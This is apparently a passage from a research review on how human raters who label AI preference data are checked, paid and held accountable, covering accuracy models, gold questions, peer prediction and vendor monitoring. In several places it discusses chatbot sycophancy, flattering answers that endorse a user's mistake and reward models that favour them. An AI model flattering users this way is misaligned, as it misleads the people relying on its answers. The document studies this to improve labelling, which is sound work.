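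They should have declined more questions, because under this payment rule answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure of being right. In the third study, people with AI and money at stake were right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 76%, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. In the second study, which had no money at stake, access to the AI raised confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

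Marcoccia and colleagues compare their results with those of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, since money and accountability both made people rely less on a machine. They also say that nobody knows whether a threat to people's reputation would have had a larger effect than a ten-cent payment. Almog's results are a reason not to assume that it would. Relying less on AI raised accuracy in the film experiments because the AI was nearly always wrong, and lowered it among the annotators because their AI was often right. Accountability is only sure to help if it makes people better at telling good advice from bad, and Almog's workers showed no such improvement.

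An employer could add a "can't tell" button to its rating form, but the film experiments suggest that raters may seldom press it after reading a fluent answer, because the answer itself makes them feel that they know.

### Errors that a careful rater can't see

In the cockpit, the correct information was always on the screen, and the participants knew it was there. They erred when they didn't look at it or didn't believe it. Accountability is well suited to preventing such errors. A rater who expects to answer for accuracy might reread the prompt and notice the penicillin allergy.

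Other errors are invisible to raters who lack expertise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment did not vary accountability, but every reader could see the mammograms, and the experienced ones were better able to tell when the image contradicted the suggestion. An inexperienced reader who expected to be questioned could have looked at the image for longer without seeing any more in it.

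Most raters are in the inexperienced reader's position on at least some tasks, such as judging a long mathematical argument or advice about an unusual disease. Suppose a group of raters sees 100 false answers. Any careful rater could detect 40 of them, but only a specialist could detect the other 60. If raters normally catch half of the 40 and accountability raises that to 90%, they will catch 36 false answers instead of 20, but they will still miss the other 60. Training a chatbot on those labels would discourage only the mistakes that raters notice.

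## Mathematical models of checking and paying raters

A rater may approve a false answer because they clicked without reading, or because they read it carefully and believed it. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how to check and pay raters, but most deal only with carelessness. They are still useful for working out which checks reveal careless rating, how to tie pay to those checks, and what effect greater care has when careful raters are usually wrong.

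### When more effort makes ratings worse

The coin-flip model of rushed rating from Liu and colleagues has no right answers, only preferences, but it is easy to adapt to pairs that do have one. If e is the share of pairs the rater treats carefully, and p is how often careful work gives the right answer, then:

accuracy = 0.5 + e(p − 0.5)

Suppose accountability raises e from 0.6 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The table shows the effect on ordinary pairs and on pairs like the antibiotics one, where the wrong answer flatters the user and most careful raters choose it. The last column assumes that five raters judge each pair independently and the majority decides.

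| Type of pair | Accuracy of careful work | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 68% → 77% | 81% → 92% |
| Wrong answer flatters the user | 40% | 44% → 41% | 39% → 33% |

On the flattering pairs, careful raters are right less than half the time, so raters who switch from guessing to careful work become less accurate. Taking a majority vote lowers accuracy further.

An employer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. If a tenth of the pairs are flattering, one rater's overall accuracy rises with effort from about 66% to 73%. It would keep rising unless flattering pairs made up more than three-quarters of the work.

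Raising p, the accuracy of careful work, would help more. If a good medical reference made careful work on the flattering pairs 60% accurate, a majority of five raters would be right 61% of the time even with e still at 0.6, and extra effort would then improve the labels. Accountability may raise p if it leads raters to look things up, but the model can't show whether it does, because p is an input.

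### Checking raters against an expert or against themselves

An employer can't observe e directly, so employers usually estimate it by having an expert judge some of the same pairs and counting how often the rater agrees. This works badly when the choice between answers is a matter of taste. Suppose 80% of careful raters and 80% of experts would choose the same answer. A perfectly careful rater would agree with a randomly chosen expert only 68% of the time, while a rater who rushes a fifth of the pairs would agree 64% of the time.

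The alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater who chooses by coin flip repeats a choice half the time, while a careful rater nearly always does. The table compares the two methods, assuming that careful raters repeat 99% of their choices. The last column shows how many checks an employer would need to tell the two raters apart with at most a 5% chance of misjudging either.

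| Method | Careful on every pair | Careful on 80% of pairs | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert | 68% | 64% | About 1,900 |
| Agreement with oneself | 99% | 89% | About 60 |

Real data are less extreme than this example. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error any test could achieve on four preference datasets, even with exact knowledge of how the population's preferences were divided. On three of them, an employer would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce this error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to review several hundred of them for each weekly assessment. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, but it would then need some way to check them.

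Consistency checks are cheaper but easier to defeat. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent without reading anything. Swapping the two answers the second time would expose that rater, but not one who always picks the longer answer. Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and remember what they chose. The formula also assumes that a rater who was careful with a pair the first time will be careful the second time.

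Comparing ratings with an expert's verdicts can reveal a consistent preference for flattery, which these checks miss, but paying raters for agreeing with the expert may not fix it. On the flattering pairs in the first table, careful raters would agree with an always-correct expert 40% of the time, and coin flippers would agree 50% of the time. If raters have no way of finding out the truth, they would earn slightly more from the bonus by flipping a coin than by rating carefully.

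### Bonuses with and without a pass mark

A company can turn checks into pay in two simple ways. Under a binary contract, raters who reach a pass mark receive a fixed bonus. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. Imperfect checks make pay depend partly on luck, and raters who dislike risk want higher pay in return, which costs the company money. Liu and colleagues compare the company's payoff with the payoff it could achieve by observing raters' effort perfectly.

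As the number of checks, n, grows, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best binary contract, which uses a pass mark, and 1/n under the best linear one, which uses proportional pay. By these formulas, quadrupling the checks from 100 to 400 would reduce the gap to about 44% of its original size under the binary contract and 25% under the linear one. No other contract can improve on the 1/n rate, although one might still have a smaller gap at any given number of checks.

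The pass mark does worse because raters adjust to it. Suppose an employer repeats 100 pairs and pays a bonus to anyone who is consistent on at least 90. On the assumptions above, a rater who is always careful is almost certain to pass. One who rushes a tenth of the pairs still passes about 97% of the time, so they have little reason to be careful with that tenth. One who rushes a fifth passes only about half the time. Raters therefore have an incentive to rush until their expected score is only a little above the pass mark, where chance still decides some bonuses. Under proportional pay, rushing another tenth of the pairs lowers a rater's pay by the same amount, however many they already rush.

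Earlier economists favoured binary contracts because they assumed that workers could choose only among a few distinct levels of effort. If raters could only be careful or careless, enough checks would tell the two apart almost perfectly. In Liu and colleagues' model, raters can choose any level in between, which is more realistic for someone rating hundreds of pairs.

The practical advice is to pay a little for every check passed instead of a lot for reaching a threshold. However, the calculations assume that the company knows how much raters dislike effort and risk, and that more careful labels are always worth at least as much to the company as less careful ones. The second assumption fails on the flattering pairs, where a well-designed contract would make the labels more biased.

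### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions avoid much of the uncertainty of expert checks because the employer can choose pairs with a clear answer. If careful raters get a question right 98% of the time, about 65 gold questions would distinguish the two raters in the example, almost as few as with consistency checks.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two criteria for choosing these questions. The correct answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a rater who answers differently may simply have different tastes. The questions should also look like the ordinary ones, or raters will recognise them and make an effort only on those. The paper suggests using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can more easily learn to spot a small set.

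To find suitable pairs cheaply, the researchers used a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer and kept the pairs it was most certain about. They tested this on six datasets of human preferences. In most of the datasets, when they looked at the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, its predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues then compared these realistic gold questions with a common survey check, instructions such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Raters who answered every check correctly were more accurate on the other questions than raters who missed at least one, and this difference was larger for the gold questions than for the instructions. They take this as a sign that realistic questions influence raters' behaviour more strongly. But the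 same pattern would appear if the questions only separated good raters from bad ones, without changing how anyone worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using gold questions to select raters, but weak evidence that the questions make raters more careful.

Letting a reward model choose the questions is also risky when the concern is sycophancy. The reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues often favoured answers that endorsed a mistake. Such a model could confidently select a flattering answer as the right one, or discard the pair as too uncertain. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the selection, which would catch wrong answers but not restore the discarded pairs. To test for sycophancy, an employer would have to write some of the questions for that purpose.

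*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check that needs no answer key. The method shows users two replies to their own prompt, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's reply. This could work well for unpaid users, whom a company can't easily test. But the stronger model's reply may not be better on every prompt, and if its replies are also more flattering, the method would give extra weight to users who like flattery.

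### Paying raters for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, an employer might pay raters for matching one another. Suppose a rater earns ten cents for making the same choice as a randomly selected colleague. A rater who expects 60% of the others to choose B earns six cents on average by choosing B and four by choosing A, regardless of which answer the rater thinks is correct. This does no harm with the antibiotics pair, where B is correct. But if the rater expects 60% to choose A, they earn more by endorsing the false answer.

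This gives raters a financial reason to conform even if they never meet and nobody knows their names. It also discourages them from using specialised knowledge. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If that person expects others to recognise only a lynx, they will earn more by writing "lynx". A pharmacist who rates health advice alongside people with no medical training would have the same reason not to use their expertise.

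Paying raters for agreeing with each other can still work when most careful raters are right. A rater can predict other careful raters' answers to an easy arithmetic question by solving it. But when a rater can predict a mistake that the others will make, this pay rewards repeating the mistake.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction schemes also use other people's answers, but they try to pay raters the most for honest ratings, even when those raters are in the minority. The original version treats each rating as a forecast of what another rater will say. Suppose that before reading the answers, everybody expects 70% of raters to prefer A. A rater who reads them and prefers B might lower that estimate to 60%, while one who prefers A might raise it to 74%. The employer records a vote for B as a 60% forecast for A and a vote for A as a 74% forecast, then pays each rater according to the forecast's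 accuracy. The rater who prefers B expects 60%, so she expects to earn the most by voting for B, even though she thinks another rater is more likely to choose A.

This works only if the employer knows all three percentages and all raters start with the same expectations and revise them in the same way. Lehmann considers these assumptions unlikely to hold in most real applications.

Raters can also earn more if they all ignore the task. If they all click on A every time, each vote is a forecast of 74% for A, and the outcome is always A. The tournament measured forecasting error with the Brier score, where lower is better. In this example the raters would score 0.13, compared with an average of 0.41 if everyone were honest, so the scheme pays most when the labels contain no information. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to abandon it, but there are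 other equilibria, and at least one pays more.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment scheme for pairwise comparisons that removes the reward for blind clicking. One rater compares two answers, A and B. A second rater compares A with a third answer to the same prompt, C, and a third rater compares B with C. If the first rater chose B, they receive a bonus when the others rank C above A and below B, and pay a penalty when the others rank C below A and above B. If C beats both or loses to both, the first rater receives nothing. Raters who all click on the same side of the screen also get nothing, because their bonuses and penalties cancel out.

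Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme and pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy. If all raters reported the opposite of their true preferences, for example, they would earn the same as if they were all honest. Existing data on sushi and music preferences did not fit the theory's assumptions perfectly, but honest reports would still have earned more than false ones.

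However, the proof assumes that raters' judgments are noisy readings of one common ranking, and that before looking at the answers, raters think each is equally likely to beat any other. The second assumption fails for a pharmacist who knows that most people believe antibiotics cure colds. The pharmacist would expect other raters to put A first and B last, and would earn more by choosing A. Even honest reports can be inaccurate, and if all the raters sincerely share the misconception, the scheme pays them well for reporting it.

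*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models without assuming that participants share starting beliefs, an assumption it calls the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that the incentive for honesty can survive differences in those beliefs if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. That diversity may be hard to achieve if one vendor recruits and trains all the raters.

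Another problem is that most guarantees concern a rater's average score. If a vendor pays a bonus to the top scorers, a rater may care more about the chance of an exceptionally high score than about the average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that no existing scheme guarantees honesty under such pay without strong assumptions. They propose one that does so for yes-or-no judgments, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance as any other strategy of exceeding any given score.

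### Answers that are more popular than expected

An employer can also change how it combines ratings instead of how it pays for them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. They then selected what they call the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that got more votes than people had predicted.

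One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be outvoted. Both groups predicted many yes votes, so "no" got more votes than predicted and won.

The method could correct the majority's error on the antibiotics pair in the same way. Suppose 60% of raters choose A and expect 90% to do the same, while the 40% who choose B realise they are in a minority and expect 70% to choose A. The average prediction for A is 82%, but only 60% choose it, so the method selects B. A vote weighted by confidence might not help, because in the Philadelphia example people on both sides were about equally confident.

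Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers usually predicted a fairly even split of answers, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

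Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal respondents the method selects the best answer that the available evidence supports. In practice, it needs some people who know the truth and also know that others don't. If the 40% who chose B assumed that everyone knows about colds and predicted 90% for B, and the rest correctly predicted 60% for A, the average prediction for A would be only 40%. Because A actually got 60%, it would be the surprisingly popular answer, and the method would wrongly select it. Raters must also answer a second question about every pair, and the method works best with many raters per pair, so an employer might reserve it for disputed cases.

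### How people respond to these payments

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty when nobody can verify the answers and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most of the schemes are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay.

In the one test of peer prediction that made the payments clear, workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. This was a 2014 experiment by Gao and others, which Lehmann describes. Mechanical Turk workers played a simple version repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. Workers on fixed pay were more truthful. However, the game made coordination unusually easy, and fixed pay may do less well on a long rating task, where telling the truth takes effort.

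Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared social and financial incentives among workers hired online to analyse content. The workers did better than chance overall, though their results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. They were more accurate under schemes that combined money with a request to think about how their peers would respond. The effort model offers a simple explanation. If most careful workers would get the answer right, workers trying to anticipate those answers have a reason to do the task properly. The experiment did not show what would happen if careful workers shared a mistake, so it does not rule out the worry about conformity.

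Lehmann classes one of the successful treatments in that experiment as the "intimidation method", in which researchers tell people that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain the formula. In Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, it produced more accurate answers than payments based on verified accuracy. It also worked in a study by Weaver and Prelec that asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. People who were asked hypothetically said 77%, while those who had to hand over the money gave 44%. Under the intimidation method, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

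These results suggest that raters may give fewer socially desirable answers if they believe honesty will earn them more money. But the results are evidence about the effect of promising this, not about the formulas used to calculate pay. The promise may be false, because under most of the formulas honesty pays best only if other people are honest too. Raters who found this out could stop trusting the employer's other instructions.

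Checking against a known answer seems to produce more effort. In an experiment by Baillon and others that Lehmann also reviews, people guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do extra unpaid work to get more evidence. They did the most extra work when their pay depended on the right answer, less when it depended on other people's guesses, and least when it was fixed.

An employer doesn't need to check every label to get this benefit. If raters care only about their average earnings, a payment of $5 on one label in 50 gives them the same incentive as ten cents on each, as long as they can't tell which label the employer will check. Raters who dislike risk would want some compensation for the uncertainty. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared a simple scheme of this kind, in which trusted evaluators occasionally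 check labels, with a large set of peer-prediction schemes. The simple scheme gave stronger guarantees of careful, honest work and needed fewer checks.

### Errors that come from shared working conditions

The calculation for a majority of five assumes that the raters err independently. Suppose instead that all five work the same shifts, and that each is right 90% of the time on good days and 64% on bad days. If good and bad days are equally common, each rater's average accuracy is still 77%. But the majority is right only 87% of the time, compared with 92% for independent raters, because all five are less accurate on the same days.

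Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that this could lead to sycophancy because raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Raters might bring that strain from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same vendor, or develop it while rating conversations about abuse and self-harm. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but report no measured effect.

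If the hypothesis is right, several of the checks in this section would miss the problem. Raters who shared the preference would agree with one another and could earn full pay under a peer-prediction scheme. They would also repeat their own choices if they were under the same strain both times. If a company tested its reward model on more labels from the same workforce, the model would predict them well. Gold questions could reveal the shift if people outside that workforce set the answers and some of the questions involved distress. An employer looking only for clear factual answers might leave such questions out.

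The paper's most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing content. Only vendors and AI companies hold the records of individual raters' work needed to test this. The proposed pilot study instead looks for signs of such a preference in the answers of three versions of a public model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training. It would use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot could show whether these features can be measured and whether they become more common after training on preferences. It couldn't trace them to tired or distressed raters, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training.

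## Interviews and field studies of paid raters

In the mathematical models, employers check raters to get accurate labels. Real vendors also design their checks to meet deadlines, catch cheating and keep costs down. Outsiders know about these checks mainly from leaked documents, journalists' interviews, legal complaints and a few academic studies.

The workforce is large and spread across many firms. In a report by The Nation (2025), a labour organiser estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, has about 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026).

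### What vendors check

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Unlike users who click a thumbs-up button, these raters didn't write the prompts, and they can lose their jobs over poor work.

The best-documented check on OpenAI's contractors is for cheating. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors. Some contractors review others' work and look for signs that a chatbot wrote it, such as repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. They also include the line "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because people who knew the signs could hide them more easily. Mercor, a company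 that recruits some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

Vendors also set time limits. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September 2025 Guardian report based on interviews with ten people who rated Google's AI. One rater had 30 minutes per task when she started, but the limit began to fall six months later and eventually reached 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each in that time. Reading two such answers at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which would leave 11 minutes for everything else, down from 26. Warning her to be more careful would do little to improve her accuracy if she had no time to look anything up.

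The most detailed allegations about monitoring concern Scale AI's platform Outlier. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, announced in its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, found that the recording could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm. Scale says that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

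A rater could pass all of these checks and still make bad judgments, as the table illustrates.

| Check | What it can reveal | How an inaccurate rater could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Approval score | How often employers rejected past work | Choose what employers usually accept |
| Time limit | Slow work | Skip the fact-checking |
| Keystroke and mouse recording | Idle time, pasted text | Work steadily and choose the wrong answer |
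| Review for signs of AI use | Writing that resembles a chatbot's | Let a chatbot choose, then write the reason by hand |

Vendors may also use gold questions or expert audits that outsiders haven't seen. But they can measure accuracy only on tasks with an established right answer, while they can measure time and activity on every task.

### Rejection without an explanation

Mechanical Turk gives each worker an approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters (employers) have accepted. For one study, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) admitted only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

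When a task requires a 95% approval rate, rejections are much riskier for a newcomer than for an experienced worker. Someone with 1,000 tasks and a 96% approval rate would fall below 95% after 11 rejections in a row. Someone with 50,000 tasks and the same rate could have more than 500 rejections in a row and still qualify. A newcomer therefore has more reason to avoid any answer that a requester might dispute.

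Workers have little power to contest a rejection. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. The researchers blame many rejections on unclear instructions and a lack of useful ways to communicate with requesters. Some platforms let requesters keep and use work they have refused to pay for.

Requesters don't always want feedback from workers. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks involving sensitive material. One had stopped collecting feedback because they thought workers exaggerated their difficulties whenever a form invited comments. Others found comments very useful, including one who learned from a worker that a task had been traumatic. The paper also notes that Mechanical Turk rates workers but has no official rating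 of requesters.

Similarly, the rule against telling OpenAI's contractors why they are under suspicion makes sense as a way to catch cheats, but it also prevents honest contractors from answering the charge. This matters more when cheating is rare, because a larger share of suspicions will be false. Suppose reviewers correctly suspect 80% of AI-written work and wrongly suspect 5% of honest work. If 5% of work is AI-written, 1,000 pieces would produce 40 correct suspicions and about 48 false ones. If 30% is AI-written, they would produce 240 correct suspicions and 35 false ones. No one has published the real error rates, though one of Cox's sources said that when reviewers ask colleagues whether a piece of work is AI-written, the answer is usually yes.

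A rater who is told only that their work lacks "authenticity", the word used in one contractor's termination letter, learns nothing about how to rate better. Secrecy about the criteria may even encourage honest raters to work more slowly and write less fluently, because fast, polished work looks suspicious. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability works best when people regard the questions as legitimate and expect their audience to care about accuracy. Reviews that look for unusual punctuation don't meet either condition well.

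### Following the requester's view

Hettiachchi and colleagues studied how workers deal with requesters whose views differ from their own. They asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to label tweets addressed to seven public figures. Each worker first marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted another 15 into types of misogynistic abuse. The researchers counted a label as accurate if it matched their own expert labels. Two of them had labelled the tweets independently, and a third, a specialist in discrimination and media law, made the final decision.

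The workers also filled in questionnaires, one of which measured "moral integrity", or how much people want their actions to match their principles. Workers who scored higher on moral integrity tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that workers had to suppress their own values to match the experts, which is harder for people who insist on acting on their principles.

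Their interviews with nine other workers make this plausible. All nine did the work mainly for money. One said that task instructions often defined hate speech in ways they disagreed with, but that "you follow the rules". Another avoided being subjective because many requesters refuse to pay for work on subjective grounds. A third said that requesters "are not looking for my opinion".

But the interviews can't confirm the explanation, because none of the nine interviewees had taken part in the labelling study. The questionnaire results are also inconsistent. Higher scores on its other scale, "moral self", which measures how closely people identify with moral values, went with greater accuracy (a correlation of 0.38). It is odd that two measures of moral character have opposite correlations with accuracy, and this is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

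Another, simpler explanation is that anyone who was quick to flag tweets was likely to lose accuracy, whether from carelessness or from a stricter view of what counts as hateful. Workers with high moral integrity scores labelled more tweets as hate speech (0.57), but the experts had labelled 90 of the 140 tweets as not hateful. A worker who never marked anything as hate speech would have scored about 64%, about the same as the workers' actual accuracy in the first half of the task, according to the published counts. One of the nine interviewees did take a stricter view, preferring to "err on the side of caution" if a tweet might make somebody uncomfortable.

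A low score in this study therefore means that a worker disagreed with the researchers, who acknowledge that their labels are not the ground truth. Scores for spotting sycophancy could have the same problem. If an employer's experts object only to answers that endorse a falsehood, a rater who also objects to excessive praise will look inaccurate. That rater can raise their score by adopting the experts' definition without getting better at spotting flattery.

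Requesters also influence workers without threatening to withhold pay. Díaz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of data annotation by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, in which workers tended to assume that requesters knew more than they did because requesters had supplied the data and the categories. When an item was ambiguous, workers tried to judge it as the requester would, often with little idea of what the labels were for. This resembles the conformity in Tetlock's experiments, but it is what the employer wants if raters are there, in Coyne's terms, to judge on the designers' behalf. It becomes a problem when an employer presents those labels as the independent views of the public.

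Preference raters may have less guidance. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically ask which output is better and give only limited instructions. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. A rater who values accuracy most might prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, while one who wants to reduce anxiety might prefer reassurance. The label doesn't record which principle decided the choice, so a vendor might know how the rater moved the mouse without knowing why they chose the reassuring answer.

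Some workers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews did not always defer to the requester. The worker who followed the rules also described sometimes putting personal values first and getting into trouble for it. A man in his sixties with more than four years' experience said that his standing on the platform gave him "a bit of power" to take his own position. His comment is consistent with how approval rates work, since a single rejection lowers the rate less for a worker with a long record of accepted work.

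### How anonymous paid raters really are

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is misleading to call crowdworkers anonymous, as researchers often do because they see only an identifier instead of a name. Mechanical Turk gives each worker a permanent 14-character identifier attached to an account that holds their full name, email address and bank details. In 2013 Lease and others showed that the worker's account elsewhere on Amazon had the same identifier, so anyone who typed it into a search engine could find the worker's product reviews and sometimes learn who they were. Some researchers have nevertheless published these identifiers in papers and datasets.

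Workers can also become more identifiable by asking for help. When a worker used Mechanical Turk to contact a researcher, for example to question a rejection or an unclear instruction, the platform passed on the worker's email address.

The ratings themselves can reveal personal information. Shmueli and colleagues note that hate speech labels can indicate a worker's politics, and the tweet study supports this. In its first half, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts on 70% of tweets, compared with 63% for right-leaning workers and 58% for centrists. An employer who keeps years of someone's ratings on health, religion and politics might learn a lot about their beliefs.

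Yet the people affected by the ratings know nothing about the raters. Cox reports that the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames, and most users probably don't realise that anyone reads their chats. If a user with a cold asks about antibiotics, the rater can't find out what the user already knew, nor can the user ask why the rater preferred a particular answer. The vendor may have a complete record of the rating, but the rater may never be asked to explain it. In the laboratory experiments that improved people's thinking, participants usually expected to discuss their judgments with someone, which is different from having software record their keystrokes.

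### Arguments for and against traceable raters

An employer who can trace ratings to individuals can see who repeats a mistake and teach them to avoid it. It can also give good raters harder tasks and credit for their work. Without that link, it could only correct the whole group.

Traceability also helps an employer find people who are not trying. One contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered, because hundreds of others rated the same prompts. That may be true in a large group. If careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and 1% of the labels come from saboteurs who reverse their own judgment, overall accuracy falls only to 79.4%. But if one of five specialists on a small project did the same, accuracy would fall to 68%. An employer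 with individual records could remove that person's labels and keep the rest.

The argument against traceability is that raters with insecure jobs will give whichever answer seems safest. Google's raters have reason to worry about their jobs. Outlook Business reports an allegation that the contractor GlobalLogic gradually replaced experienced raters, some of whom had earned $28 to $32 an hour, with lower-paid workers after the experienced raters began to demand better pay and conditions. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites a 2024 investigation that found one platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. A Google rater quoted by the Guardian asked for anonymity, fearing professional reprisal. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among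 the problems American data workers face.

These accounts show that raters have a motive to play it safe, and the interviews on hate speech show that some workers put a requester's rules ahead of their own opinions. None of this evidence shows how often this changes a rating, or whether the change makes it less accurate. Interviewees can explain what they thought a reviewer wanted, but they can't know how they would have rated the same answers without one.

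The people who talk to journalists and unions may also be unusual. People who have lost their jobs have more reason to complain than those who are content at work, and current contractors may be breaking a confidentiality rule by talking. Interviews are better at uncovering rules and workarounds. A survey of label accuracy would not have revealed that reviewers must hide the reasons for their suspicions, or that a rater was choosing bad answers on purpose.

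Employers can also get many of the benefits of traceability without revealing raters' identities to everyone. A vendor needs to know whom to pay, but the developer could receive a code instead of a name. Someone other than the person who decides whether to keep a rater can give that rater feedback. Vendors and developers still have to decide who on their staff should be able to connect a name with a rating.

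### Recording how a dataset was labelled

*CrowdWorkSheets* could help fill the gaps in public preference datasets. It lists questions for dataset developers to answer when they release their data. Díaz and colleagues ask who the annotators were, what instructions and pay they received, how they could communicate with the developers, and how the developers assessed quality. They also ask whether annotators knew how the data would be used and could later withdraw their contributions.

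The list could be extended to cover accountability. It has no direct questions about whether raters expected to justify their choices, whether they knew this before they began, or who could connect a rating with a name. A developer could answer all three in a few sentences without revealing anything about a particular rater. Reporting how often reviewers overturned ratings, and whether raters learned why, would also help.

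Researchers who want to study individual raters need to know which ratings came from the same person. Shmueli and colleagues recommend replacing platform identifiers with codes that nobody can convert back. A researcher could then check whether a rater began to favour agreeable answers after a run of rejections, if the dataset also recorded the rejections and the order of the work. But Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing details such as age or ethnicity can make annotators identifiable. If a dataset contains only one pharmacist over 65 from a small country, removing the platform identifier won't keep that person anonymous. A developer could publish such details only as group totals and let approved researchers study the individual records under supervision.
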